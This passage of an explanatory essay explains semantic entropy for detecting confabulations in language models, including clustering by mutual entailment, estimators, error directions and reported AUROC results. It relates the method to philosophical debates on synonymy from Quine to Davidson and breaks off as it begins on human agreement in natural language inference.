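# What counts as saying the same thing when measuring a language model's uncertainty

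## How does grouping answers by meaning give an uncertainty score?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs. A language model's "uncertainty" usually means how widely the probability is spread across these answers. If twenty runs all give the same answer, most of the probability is on that answer. If they give fifteen different answers, the probability is spread thinly, and a user has less reason to rely on any of them.

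Semantic entropy is one way to measure a model's uncertainty. It is calculated by sampling several answers to a question, grouping those that mean the same thing, and measuring how widely the probability is spread over the groups. Its main purpose is to detect confabulations. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, so that it changes with details that ought not to matter, such as the random seed (the number that sets off the random draws). In the paper's example, a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets correctly answers KRAS G12C on some runs but answers KRAS G12D on others. The score does not detect an error that the model repeats on every run, because the meaning of the answers does not vary.

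Grouping answers by meaning matters because a model can word the same answer in different ways. Asked for the capital of France, it might produce "Paris" on one run and "It's Paris" on the next. Any measure that compares strings of text would treat these as different answers and count the difference as uncertainty. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to avoid this error.

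### Entropy over wordings and entropy over meanings

Entropy, in the sense used in information theory, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p ln p, summed over all possible outcomes.

The quantity −ln p is zero for an outcome that is certain and grows as the outcome becomes less likely. The formula averages this quantity over all outcomes, weighting each by its probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A question scores 0 if it always gets the same answer, 0.69 if it has two equally likely answers, and 2.30 if it has ten.

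A language model's entropy can be computed over whole strings of text, where the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This entropy mixes the spread over answers with the spread over ways of phrasing each answer. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this problem with two imagined models that answer the question "What is the capital of France?"

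| Probability | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Paris | Paris |
| 0.4 | Rome | It's Paris |
| 0.1 | London | London |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.94 | 0.33 |

For the second model, "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group with a probability of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and "London" keeps its 0.1. The entropy is now −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230, or about 0.33. The first model gave three different cities, so its entropy stays at 0.94. Both models gave their three answers the same probabilities, so the difference of about 0.6 nats comes entirely from judging that "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, while the first model's answers all differ in meaning.

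*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) gives a clean general definition of semantic entropy. A function f assigns each possible answer its meaning in the context of the question. If s is a randomly drawn answer, then f(s) is a randomly drawn meaning, and semantic entropy is the ordinary entropy of f(s). It differs from entropy over wordings only because f gives the same value to answers that mean the same thing.

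### Deciding which answers match

In practice, f has to be a test that a computer can run, and it is usually based on entailment. Text A entails text B when B must be true if A is. Researchers in language technology use a looser sense, in which A entails B if a reader of A would take B to be true. "Paris is the capital of France" entails "France has a capital", but not the reverse. "France's capital is Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other. This mutual entailment, also called bidirectional entailment, is the working test for whether two texts mean the same thing.

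Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and some models are trained specifically for it. Kuhn and colleagues used one of these, a DeBERTa-large language model trained on MNLI, a standard NLI dataset. Farquhar and colleagues chose a general-purpose model, GPT-3.5, for their main experiments after finding that its entailment labels agreed well with those of human raters. The equivalence judge is whatever decides whether two answers mean the same thing, whether that is an NLI model, a chatbot or a person.

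The judge needs the question as well as the answers. "Paris" entails nothing on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as the full sentence. The 2023 method therefore joins the question to each answer before passing the pair to the NLI model. The 2024 version gives GPT-3.5 the question and two possible answers and prompts it to judge whether the first entails the second, then swaps the answers in a second call. Because the question is included, two answers can count as the same for one question and different for another.

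Sorting answers into separate groups also requires sameness to be an equivalence relation, which means it must be reflexive (every answer matches itself), symmetric (if A matches B, then B matches A) and transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C). Any relation with all three properties divides a set into groups that don't overlap and leave nothing out. Testing entailment in both directions guarantees symmetry but not transitivity, which the sorting procedure relies on without checking.

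That procedure works through the sampled answers in order:

1. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
2. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of an existing group. The judge decides whether the old answer entails the new one and whether the new one entails the old, both times with the question attached.
3. If the judge returns "entailment" both times, add the new answer to that group. Otherwise go on to the first member of the next group.
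4. If the answer matches no group's first member, start a new group with it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no answers are left.

The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it assigns each answer to a group once and never revises the choice. It compares each new answer with only the first member of each existing group, which keeps the number of comparisons low. Ten answers that all match require nine comparisons, or eighteen calls to the judge, and ten that all differ require forty-five comparisons, or ninety calls. Checking one member per group relies on transitivity, by which an answer that matches one member should match them all. Kuhn and colleagues concede that a real judge is "soft" and sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so the groups may depend on the order in which the answers arrive. They found no noticeable problem from this when they inspected their outputs.

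### From groups to a number

Write x for the question, s for an answer and c for a group. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers s in group c

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), summed over the groups c.

Nobody can list every string a model might produce, so researchers estimate the value from a sample of answers. Farquhar and colleagues add up the probabilities of the sampled answers within each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and put the results into the formula. They also adjust for length by replacing the sum of the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens with their average. Without this adjustment, long answers would look improbable merely for being long, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below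 one. They acknowledge that this step has had some empirical success but has little theoretical justification.

Many commercial models do not reveal token probabilities. For these, Farquhar and colleagues propose a "discrete" version that only counts the answers in each group. If six of ten sampled answers fall in one group, three in another and one in a third, the groups get probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the score is 0.90. The score is 0 if all ten answers have the same meaning, 0.33 if one differs (as in the Paris example), 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if each has a different meaning. Farquhar and colleagues report that this version performs about as well as the one that uses token probabilities.

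Because of the 2.30 ceiling, counting can underestimate uncertainty. If a model spread its probability evenly over twenty meanings, its true semantic entropy would be 3.00, but a sample of ten answers can include at most ten of those meanings. The missing meanings contribute nothing to the estimate, so it comes out too low. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives evidence that the discrete version underestimates the true value on average at typical sample sizes. Ciosek and colleagues use Bayesian statistics to address the shortage of samples. Their method keeps a running estimate of how probability is distributed over meanings, including ones not yet seen, and continues sampling only while that estimate is still uncertain. It matched the detection quality of the 2024 method with 59% of the samples.

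### Merging lowers the score and splitting raises it

Sampling error is a matter for statisticians. Errors by the equivalence judge follow a simpler rule. Take two groups with probabilities a and b. Kept apart, they contribute −a ln a − b ln b to the entropy. Merged, they contribute −(a + b) ln(a + b). Subtracting the second from the first gives the amount that merging takes off the score:

a ln((a + b)/a) + b ln((a + b)/b).

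Both logarithms are of numbers no smaller than one, so neither term can be negative. Merging two groups therefore never raises semantic entropy, and it lowers it whenever both groups have nonzero probability. Splitting a group reverses this, so it never lowers the score. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the expression equals 0.62, which matches the drop from 0.94 to 0.33 in the Paris table, allowing for rounding. For a given total a + b, the drop is largest when the two groups are equally probable, and a single merger lowers the score by at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

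The judge's mistakes affect the score in predictable directions. A false split, which puts answers with the same meaning into different groups, makes the model look less certain than it is and can raise a false alarm. A false merge, which puts answers with different meanings into one group, makes the model look more certain and can hide a confabulation. A judge that accepts every pair would give every question a score of 0. A judge that accepts only identical strings would measure entropy over wordings, which brings back the problem that semantic entropy was meant to solve. Real judges fall between these extremes. If a stricter judge only splits groups that a more lenient one would form, it can raise scores but never lower them. With ten answers and the discrete version, mistakes can change the score considerably. If all ten answers mean the same thing, wrongly separating one raises the score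 from 0 to 0.33. If the answers are split evenly between two meanings, wrongly merging them lowers the score from 0.69 to 0.

This rule has two qualifications. A misjudged answer sometimes leaves one group and joins another, which is a split followed by a merge and can raise or lower the entropy. The rule also depends on weighting each group by its probability, as both versions in the 2024 paper do. The 2023 paper defines semantic entropy with these weights but estimates it without them, as the plain average of −ln p(c | x) over the groups found, so a very rare meaning counts as much as a dominant one. Suppose two groups have a probability of 0.495 each and a third has 0.01. Merging the first two lowers the true entropy from 0.74 to 0.06 but raises the unweighted average from 2.00 to 2.31. Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning (OATML), the research group behind both papers, describes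 the change of estimator in its blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* and says that the weighted form gave much better results.

### How well the score picks out wrong answers

Researchers usually grade an uncertainty score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got wrong has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen question it got right. (Kuhn and colleagues' wording reverses the two, evidently by mistake.) Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the ranking matters, so an equivalence judge that raised every question's score by the same amount would leave the AUROC unchanged. Errors that affect some questions more than others can lower it, for instance when a judge splits long correct answers with the same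 meaning into separate groups more often than it splits short wrong ones.

The 2023 experiments used OPT, a family of openly available models, with up to 30 billion parameters, and sampled ten answers per question. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions answered from memory, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.828, slightly above the 0.802 for the best version of entropy over wordings. The gap was also small on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage it is given, at 0.767 to 0.753. On TriviaQA, the model's answers fell into 1.89 groups on average when it was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Just counting the groups gave an AUROC of 0.79, which suggests that much of the signal comes from the grouping and rather little from the probabilities. OATML later reported that bugs in the code had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

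Farquhar and colleagues made the method widely known with a study published in *Nature* in June 2024. They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, real Google queries, and school arithmetic problems. This gave 30 pairs of task and model. For each question, they drew ten sentence-length answers to calculate the entropy. They drew one more at a low temperature, a setting that favours the most probable tokens, and treated it as the model's actual answer. GPT-4 marked that answer right or wrong by deciding whether it meant the same as the reference answer. Both the uncertainty score and the marking therefore depend on judging whether answers mean the same thing.

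| Method | Mean AUROC over 30 pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

P(True) shows the model its own sampled answers and bases the uncertainty score on the probability the model gives to the proposed answer being true. Embedding regression trains a small classifier on the model's internal state, using questions already marked right or wrong. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, and it beat both methods. It led entropy over wordings by about ten points, a far larger gap than in 2023, and its averages for the different model families and sizes all lay between 0.78 and 0.81. A gap that size, repeated across model families, is unlikely to be due to chance. The discrete version also beat the baselines on biographies written by GPT-4, which the researchers tested by breaking each biography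 into single claims and generating questions that each claim would answer.

It is less clear how far these numbers apply to current systems. The models in the main comparison date from 2023 and are weak by 2026 standards. The team also withheld the passages that came with some datasets, because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and the paper suggests that it might become more competitive for very capable models.

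Still, semantic entropy remains a standard tool. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) calls it "the foundational work" among methods that sort answers into groups, and uses it as the representative meaning-based score in its experiments. The survey also lists variants from the same year that keep the grouping but change the steps around it. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) builds a hallucination detector by combining the discrete version with the token probabilities of the same sampled answers. In medicine, *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* reports an AUROC of 0.76 on 1,670 questions from a British examination for specialists in obstetrics and gynaecology, against 0.62 for perplexity, which is computed from token probabilities without any grouping. The added computation is moderate. OATML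 puts the total at roughly ten times that of a single plain answer, and considers about five samples enough for most purposes.

### What the formula takes for granted

None of the mathematics defines when two answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues introduce their equivalence relation as a "placeholder" and later use mutual entailment for it. Ciosek and colleagues leave f unspecified, as an implementation detail. Both Oxford papers acknowledge the gap in the same words: "Theories of meaning are contested", but "for specific models and deployment contexts many considerations can be set aside". They add that comparisons between very different models or contexts call for care.

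The 2023 paper defines two sequences as having the same meaning "if and only if" they entail each other. The 2024 paper weakens this to "only if" and mentions cases in which mutual entailment does not guarantee the same meaning. Mutual entailment is therefore only a necessary condition in the later paper, which uses it in place of a definition.

We can safely set theories of meaning aside when the answers are capital cities, since any plausible theory would group "Paris" with "It's Paris". Doing so is a bigger assumption when one answer gives only half of what another gives, adds "probably" to the same claim, or expresses a moral judgement in different terms. Two careful people could sort ten such answers differently. If one finds a single meaning and the other finds two with five answers each, the uncertainty score is 0 for the first person's grouping and 0.69 for the second's.

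## What do philosophers say it takes for two sentences to mean the same?

A definition of sameness of meaning should settle who is right when one person sorts ten answers into a single meaning and another sorts them into two. Philosophers argued over whether such a definition exists, mostly in short papers from 1949 to 1968. They were working on other problems that depend on synonymy, the relation between expressions that have the same meaning. These problems included whether some sentences are true purely because of what their words mean, and what follows from a report of what somebody said or believed. Several of the arguments lead to the conclusion that nobody can explain synonymy, or that no two expressions are synonymous.

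### Naming the same thing is not enough

Two expressions can pick out the same thing without meaning the same. "The Evening Star" and "the Morning Star" both name the planet Venus, but it took astronomical observation to discover this, because thinking about the words alone couldn't reveal it. The philosopher Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, takes this example from the logician Gottlob Frege and adds others. "9" and "the number of the planets" named the same number when he was writing, since Pluto still counted as a planet, but they differ in meaning. The same is true of general terms. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and the reverse, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of exactly the same animals. Philosophers call such terms coextensive, even though they differ in meaning.

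Reports of speech show that two sentences need more than the same reference to mean the same. Galileo said that the earth moves, and the earth is the third planet from the sun, but it does not follow that Galileo said that the third planet from the sun moves (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)*, 1998). Philosophers disagree about how much more sameness of meaning requires.

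### Quine's circle

Quine takes up synonymy while examining analytic truths, which are sentences like "No bachelor is married" that seem to be true because of their meaning, whatever the facts. If "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms, one can replace the word with the phrase and get "No unmarried man is married", which is true by logic alone. Synonymy and logic together would then explain analytic truth, but synonymy itself would still need explaining. Quine considers definition, interchangeability and semantic rules, and argues that one can't use any of them as an explanation without already understanding what it was supposed to explain.

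Dictionary compilers define "bachelor" as "unmarried man" because they believe people already use the two expressions synonymously, so the definition cannot be what makes them synonymous. Quine allows an exception for new abbreviations, where stipulating what the abbreviation stands for does create a synonym, but few ordinary words entered the language that way.

Interchangeability, a test that goes back to Leibniz, seems more promising. It counts two expressions as synonymous if swapping one for the other never turns a true sentence into a false one. Quine sets aside trivial exceptions such as "'Bachelor' has less than ten letters", which becomes false if "unmarried man" replaces "bachelor" but is about the word rather than bachelors. The main difficulty is that the test depends on which sentences the language contains. In a language that can only describe which things have which properties,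 "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are interchangeable, so passing the test shows only that two expressions are coextensive, meaning that they apply to the same things.

To separate synonyms from terms that merely apply to the same things, the language needs a word like "necessarily". "Necessarily, all and only bachelors are bachelors" stays true when "unmarried men" replaces the last word. "Necessarily, all and only creatures with hearts are creatures with kidneys" is false, because the match is an accident of biology. The substitution test now gives the right results, but using it requires knowing when "necessarily" applies. In the narrow sense the argument needs, it applies only to analytic truths, which synonymy was supposed to explain. Quine compares this reasoning to "a closed curve in space".

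The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to avoid the vagueness of ordinary speech by designing artificial languages with explicit semantic rules that specify which sentences are analytic. Quine objects that such rules identify the analytic sentences of one particular language without explaining what "analytic" means. He argues that a truth is a starting point only when a logician chooses to derive others from it, so asking which truths are semantic rules in themselves is like asking which points in Ohio are starting points.

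After showing that coextension falls short of synonymy, Quine concedes that, for most purposes, coextension is "the nearest approximation to synonymy we need care about". He is arguing against a notion of synonymy strong enough to support a theory of analytic truth.

### A defence from ordinary usage

In the best-known reply, *In Defense of a Dogma*, Grice and Strawson (1956) accuse Quine of concluding that a notion makes no sense because nobody has explained it satisfactorily. He wants a strict definition that uses no word from the same family, and they argue that few notions could meet that standard. People explain "morally wrong" with words like "blameworthy", and "true" with words like "false" and "statement", yet nobody concludes that "morally wrong" and "true" are meaningless. They also find his exception for stipulated abbreviations odd. They compare him to a man who understands how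 one thing fits into another when somebody made it to fit, but says that he cannot understand fitting in any other case.

Grice and Strawson's main positive argument is that philosophers who use the word "analytic" apply it to, withhold it from, and hesitate over more or less the same sentences. They agree even on sentences that nobody taught them to classify, so they cannot be reciting a list. Grice and Strawson conclude that these philosophers must be responding to some difference between the sentences.

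They think it is even more paradoxical to deny the distinction between "means the same" and "does not mean the same". Talk of correct and incorrect translation would become meaningless. And if it makes sense to ask what a sentence means, synonymy can be roughly defined. Two sentences are synonymous when any true answer to "What does it mean?" for one is also true for the other. So anyone who gives up sameness of meaning for sentences must also give up the idea that sentences have meaning.

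The two philosophers also explain one notion in Quine's circle, logical impossibility, without formally defining it. Suppose X says that a neighbour's three-year-old understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of mathematical logic, and Y says that a neighbour's three-year-old is an adult. A listener will at first take both remarks as exaggerations. If both speakers insist that they mean them literally, the listener will not believe X, but would have to accept the claim if the child explained the theory correctly. The listener cannot say what would show that Y was right, and will end up suspecting that Y does not know what some of the words mean. The explanation relies on the difference between not believing someone and not understanding them, and neither idea belongs to the circle.

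Grice and Strawson's reply succeeds against the claim that an undefined notion must be empty. Their argument from agreement is less secure, because they admit that a shared mistaken theory could also lead people to classify sentences alike, and they report no data on how much people agree. Some of Quine's later defenders add that "analytic" is a theorist's term, so the way people use it cannot make up for the lack of a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003, revised June 2026) still treats as open one of Quine's challenges, which is to explain how a dictionary differs from an encyclopedia, that is, what separates an analytic truth from a belief that is merely obvious and widespread, such as that there have been black dogs.

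### Rival translations

In his 1960 book *Word and Object*, Quine gives a later argument that does not depend on how anyone defines synonymy. He imagines a linguist who must translate an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit", then tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in different situations and noting when the speaker agrees. Such tests can match the two sentences quite well, but they cannot show whether the word "gavagai" stands for rabbits or for brief stages in the lives of rabbits, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a rabbit stage. To go further, the linguist has to adopt hypotheses about the language's grammar, and a rival could adopt different ones and still fit the same evidence by translating other expressions differently.

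Quine concludes that two manuals for translating a foreign language into English could both fit everything that speakers are disposed to say, yet translate the same sentence into English sentences that are not equivalent in any plausible sense. He also concludes that no further fact would make one manual right. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of translation.

Davidson's *On Saying That* (1968) shows that the problem also arises between two speakers of English. Suppose someone says, "There's a hippopotamus in the refrigerator," then explains that it is roundish, has a wrinkled skin and costs a dime, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. Eventually the best guess is that he means by "hippopotamus" what other people mean by "orange". But Davidson holds that, beyond a certain point, even more information would not settle whether he uses words as we do and has strange beliefs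 or we have translated him wrongly, because an interpreter has to work out his meanings and his beliefs together.

Carnap (1955) was more hopeful. *Meaning and synonymy in natural languages* argues that linguists can study meaning empirically, much as they study other features of language. They can ask whether a speaker would apply a word to imaginary cases as well as real ones, for example to an animal like a horse but with a single horn. The answers can reveal a difference in meaning between terms that happen to be true of the same actual things. Carnap adds that the method would work even for a robot, so it does not rely on ideas in a speaker's mind. The method narrows the range of possible translations, but it does not answer Quine, who could reply that the linguist must first translate the descriptions of the imaginary cases.

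The indeterminacy has limits, even in Quine's own account. The more directly a sentence depends on what speakers can see and hear, the less its translations can differ. Davidson accepts the thesis but denies that it rules out correct reports of what other people say. On his view, if there is one right way to report someone, there are other right ways that use sentences not synonymous with the first.

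### Are any two expressions exact synonyms?

Before these exchanges, Carnap had tried to construct a relation strict enough for reports of belief. He assigned each expression an intension, roughly what it stands for across all the ways the world could have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* credits him with inventing what later became possible-worlds semantics, in which the content of a sentence is the set of possible situations where it is true. But a person can believe one sentence and not another with the same intension. *Mates and the hierarchy* (Rattan and Durand, 2022) explains that Carnap therefore added a condition on structure. Two sentences are intensionally isomorphic when they have the same structure and their matching parts have the same intensions. "All brothers are brothers" and "All brothers are male siblings" have the same intension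 but are not isomorphic, because the single word "brothers" in the first corresponds to the compound phrase "male siblings" in the second.

Benson Mates found an argument in 1950 that seems to defeat even this stricter relation. Rattan and Durand set it out with words that Hilary Putnam later supplied. Suppose for the sake of illustration that "Greek" and "Hellene" are perfect synonyms, and compare these sentences:

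- Nobody doubts that everyone who thinks that all Greeks are Greeks thinks that all Greeks are Greeks.
- Nobody doubts that everyone who thinks that all Greeks are Greeks thinks that all Greeks are Hellenes.

The sentence that ends in "Greeks" is surely true. The one that ends in "Hellenes" seems false, since somebody might well doubt it without being confused about the two words, just by suspecting, perhaps wrongly, that someone else is. Yet the sentences differ only in that one word, and the two words are supposed to be synonyms. Mates pointed out that his argument works equally well against any other adequate account of synonymy. Putnam noted that if we take the argument at face value, no two terms are synonyms, including "Greek" and "Hellene."

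Several philosophers have tried to block that conclusion. Alonzo Church and Wilfrid Sellars distinguished a speaker's own use of a word from the use that the speaker attributes to other people. On their view, a person who doubts the sentence about Hellenes is really wondering whether someone has understood the word "Hellene". Davidson answers that this works only if we can separate what people mean by their words from what they believe about the world, and Quine rejects that separation. Båve argues in *A Pragmatic Defense of Millianism* that synonyms are always interchangeable, despite Mates's apparent counterexamples. He defends the theory that a name means simply what it names, and attributes the counterexamples to what people convey by using a sentence beyond its meaning. Rattan and Durand propose that synonymy comes in several strengths. Two words can share their ordinary sense and still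 differ in a higher-order sense that matters only inside reports about other people's beliefs. All of these replies preserve synonymy, but each relies on a theory that other philosophers dispute.

Nelson Goodman had already reached a conclusion like Putnam's with a different argument. Goodman (1949), in *On Likeness of Meaning*, tries to explain meaning using only the actual things that words apply to, without possible worlds or ideas in the mind. "Unicorn" and "centaur" are a problem for this approach because they differ in meaning but both apply to nothing. Goodman therefore requires synonyms to match both in what they apply to and in what all their compounds apply to. "Unicorn" and "centaur" fail this test because "unicorn-picture" and "centaur-picture" apply to different pictures.

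No two different words have the same meaning by Goodman's test. He would class the phrase "a bachelor who is not an unmarried man" as a bachelor-description but not as an unmarried-man-description. The compounds "bachelor-description" and "unmarried-man-description" therefore apply to different things, and the same argument works for any other pair of words. On this view, words can only be more or less alike in meaning, much as texts are in the graded similarity scores that some researchers now use to compare them.

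Goodman's argument depends on its compound terms, and someone who thinks "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms can answer that the phrase describes an unmarried man just as much as it describes a bachelor. Goodman could reply that each compound is a separate term with its own range of application, but then a learner would have to master an unlimited number of them one at a time. Quine accepted a milder version of the conclusion. He agreed that no two expressions are alike in all their psychological associations or in poetic quality, but he set that kind of sameness aside because it has no bearing on truth.

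### Saying what someone else said

Galileo supposedly said "Eppur si muove". He spoke no English, but "Galileo said that the earth moves" still reports him correctly. Davidson analyses this report as two utterances, "Galileo said that" followed by "The earth moves", where "that" refers to the second utterance. The report is true if something Galileo uttered and the reporter's second utterance make the two of them "samesayers", meaning that the reporter's words have the same import in the reporter's context as Galileo's had in his.

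This analysis relies on a judgement that two utterances are synonymous, and Davidson does not try to define it. He asks his readers to accept it "not as the foundation of a theory of language", but as an unanalysed part of an idiom that everyone already uses. He is asking for much less than Quine refused to accept. A reporter only has to judge whether these English words will serve, on this occasion, for those Italian ones, while a theory of meaning would have to explain what makes any two sentences synonymous, in any context and for any purpose.

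Quine observed in *Word and Object* that no fixed standard determines how far a report may depart from the speaker's original words, and that the permitted distance usually depends on the report's purpose. A journalist summarising a minister's speech and a lawyer preparing a libel case could both begin a sentence with "The minister said that", but a paraphrase good enough for the journalist might make the lawyer's sentence false.

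Biro (2021), in *What Galileo Said*, uses tense to argue against Davidson's account. English normally uses the past tense in the report "Galileo said that the Earth moved". Spoken on its own, "The Earth moved" does not say what Galileo said, so the two utterances are not samesayings. The report is still correct, and Biro concludes that its two clauses cannot be independent in the way Davidson claims. If he is right, Davidson is wrong about the grammar of reports. But people would still be judging whether a report is faithful to what the speaker said, so the objection does little to weaken the idea of sameness for a purpose.

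### Mutual entailment as a definition

Some philosophical accounts of sameness of meaning also rely on mutual entailment, the usual working test for semantic entropy. Quine mentions a definition on which two statements are synonymous when the sentence that joins them with "if and only if" is analytic, which amounts to mutual entailment. In possible-worlds semantics, two sentences have the same content exactly when they are true in the same possible situations, which is also when they entail each other. The test ignores differences of word order, grammar and tone, which is useful for grouping "Paris" with "It's Paris".

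Mutual entailment is too coarse to be a general definition of sameness of meaning. A entails B if there is no possible situation in which A is true and B is false. "Two and two make four" and "There are infinitely many prime numbers" are true in every possible situation, so each entails the other, but someone can understand and believe one without having heard of the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Bachelors are unmarried or the moon is blue" follows from "Bachelors are unmarried", yet the concept of a bachelor contains nothing about the colour of the moon. Both sentences are necessarily true, so here too each entails the other.

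False answers cause more trouble. Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24, which is 408, and gives ten different wrong answers on ten runs. Each answer is false in every possible situation, so there is no situation in which "it is 398" is true and "it is 418" is false. "It is 398" therefore entails "it is 418", and the reverse also holds. A judge that applied the strict definition would put all ten answers in one group. The score would be 0 when it should be 2.30, and a model that was guessing would appear completely certain.

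In other cases, mutual entailment is too strict a test. "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" and "Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" give the same answer to the question of who wrote the book, because Mark Twain was Clemens's pen name. A reader who doesn't know this cannot infer either sentence from the other. If ten answers divide evenly between the two names, a judge without this information will sort them into two groups, and the entropy will be 0.69 instead of 0.

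One remedy is to let the judge use some background facts, but not all of them, because a true sentence follows from any set of premises that already includes it. Suppose a model is asked to name a noble gas and answers "neon" on one run and "argon" on another. Both answers are true, so if the judge could use every fact, each would entail the other and the judge would merge two different answers. The judge therefore needs a rule for which facts it may use. "Only those that belong to the meanings of the words" is not a usable rule, because applying it requires the line between dictionary and encyclopedia that Quine challenged philosophers to draw.

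The word "must" in the definition of entailment can be read in two ways, and neither sorts both earlier examples as a user would want. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam separated what is true in every possible situation from what people can know without investigating the world. "Water is H2O" may well be true in every possible situation, although it took chemistry to discover it. On Kripke's view of names, the same goes for "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens". So if entailment concerns possible situations, the two sentences about *Huckleberry Finn* entail each other whether or not anybody knows it, but so do all the wrong answers to the multiplication. If entailment concerns what someone could work out by reasoning alone, the Twain sentences don't entail each other, but the wrong answers still do, because reasoning alone shows that they are all false.

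Grice and Strawson suggest that two statements are synonymous if, given the same assumptions about which other statements are true, any experience confirms or disconfirms both to the same degree. They offer this definition only to show that Quine's view of evidence leaves room for synonymy. Quine answered in *Word and Object* that one can add the assumptions to each statement as an "if" clause, and that the definition then distinguishes no pair that his own behavioural test doesn't already distinguish. This is a serious objection to a theory that has to cover every possible set of assumptions, but someone sorting answers to a single question can use one set throughout.

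Language technology uses a looser notion of entailment, based on what a reader would infer. This notion avoids the arithmetical collapse, because no ordinary reader would infer from "it is 398" that it is 418. It also brings in whatever background knowledge the reader has. The drawback is that entailment then depends on readers' habits of inference rather than on logic, and those habits may differ from reader to reader.

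### Which doubts reach a working test

The designer of a hallucination detector needs much less than these philosophers were looking for. The detector has to sort perhaps ten answers to one question, for a user who wants to know whether the model is guessing. Quine's circle hardly affects that task, because a judge can sort answers consistently without an independent explanation of synonymy, and his own remark about coextension suggests that something weaker will usually do. His argument that no clear line separates meaning from common knowledge does apply. Nobody can build a judge that goes by meaning alone, so every judge relies on some facts, whether or not its designer chose them.

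Rival translations are unlikely to matter when all ten answers come from one model, in one language, within a few seconds. The problem in the hippopotamus example, that speakers can mean different things by the same word, is more realistic when researchers compare scores across very different models, or when the answers contain words like "fair" that people use in different ways. Goodman's argument bears only on the general theory of meaning. A doctor who asks which protein a drug targets does not care which phrases count as bachelor-descriptions, although someone must still decide how alike two answers must be for the doctor's purpose.

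Mates's doubt matters for questions about what somebody believes, doubts or said. Quine recalls Russell's example of King George IV, who wished to know whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*. Scott was the author, but "whether Scott was Scott" would be a bad answer to the question of what the king wished to know. A judge that treats two terms for the same person or thing as interchangeable will go wrong here, even though doing so works well on most trivia and medical questions.

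The defects of mutual entailment are the most immediate because the detectors use this test. Whether two answers should count as the same depends on the question. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" are the same answer to "Who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*?" but different answers to "What was Mark Twain's real name?", where only "Samuel Clemens" is right. Attaching the question to each answer helps, provided the judge distinguishes questions about a person's name from questions about the person.

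Davidson's reporter makes decisions of this sort every day without a theory of meaning. Grice and Strawson indicate that, to show these decisions are more than personal taste, people who make them separately would have to agree, including on pairs they have never seen before. In 1956 they appealed to that agreement without measuring it, but researchers have since measured it for entailment.

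## How far do people agree on what follows from what?

In studies of natural language inference (NLI), people read a premise, which they take as true, and judge whether a hypothesis follows from it. These studies use the looser, reader-based definition of entailment from Ido Dagan and colleagues. Some linguists wanted stricter rules about how much knowledge of the world a reader may use. Others, notably Christopher Manning, replied that untrained people should judge as they naturally would, and the builders of the large datasets followed Manning's advice. They usually collect a handful of judgments on each pair and keep the majority label. This works if readers are broadly alike and disagree only through inattention. If readers divide into groups that judge differently, the majority label records only the larger group's judgment.

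### Fifty ratings for each pair

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tried to find out which of these is true. They drew 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed every pair to 50 crowdworkers, who are paid small amounts for short online tasks. The workers rated each pair by moving a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". The instructions gave the example of a woman standing on a beach with her feet in the water, who is certainly outside, certainly not in her living room, and may or may not have brown hair. After they removed unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

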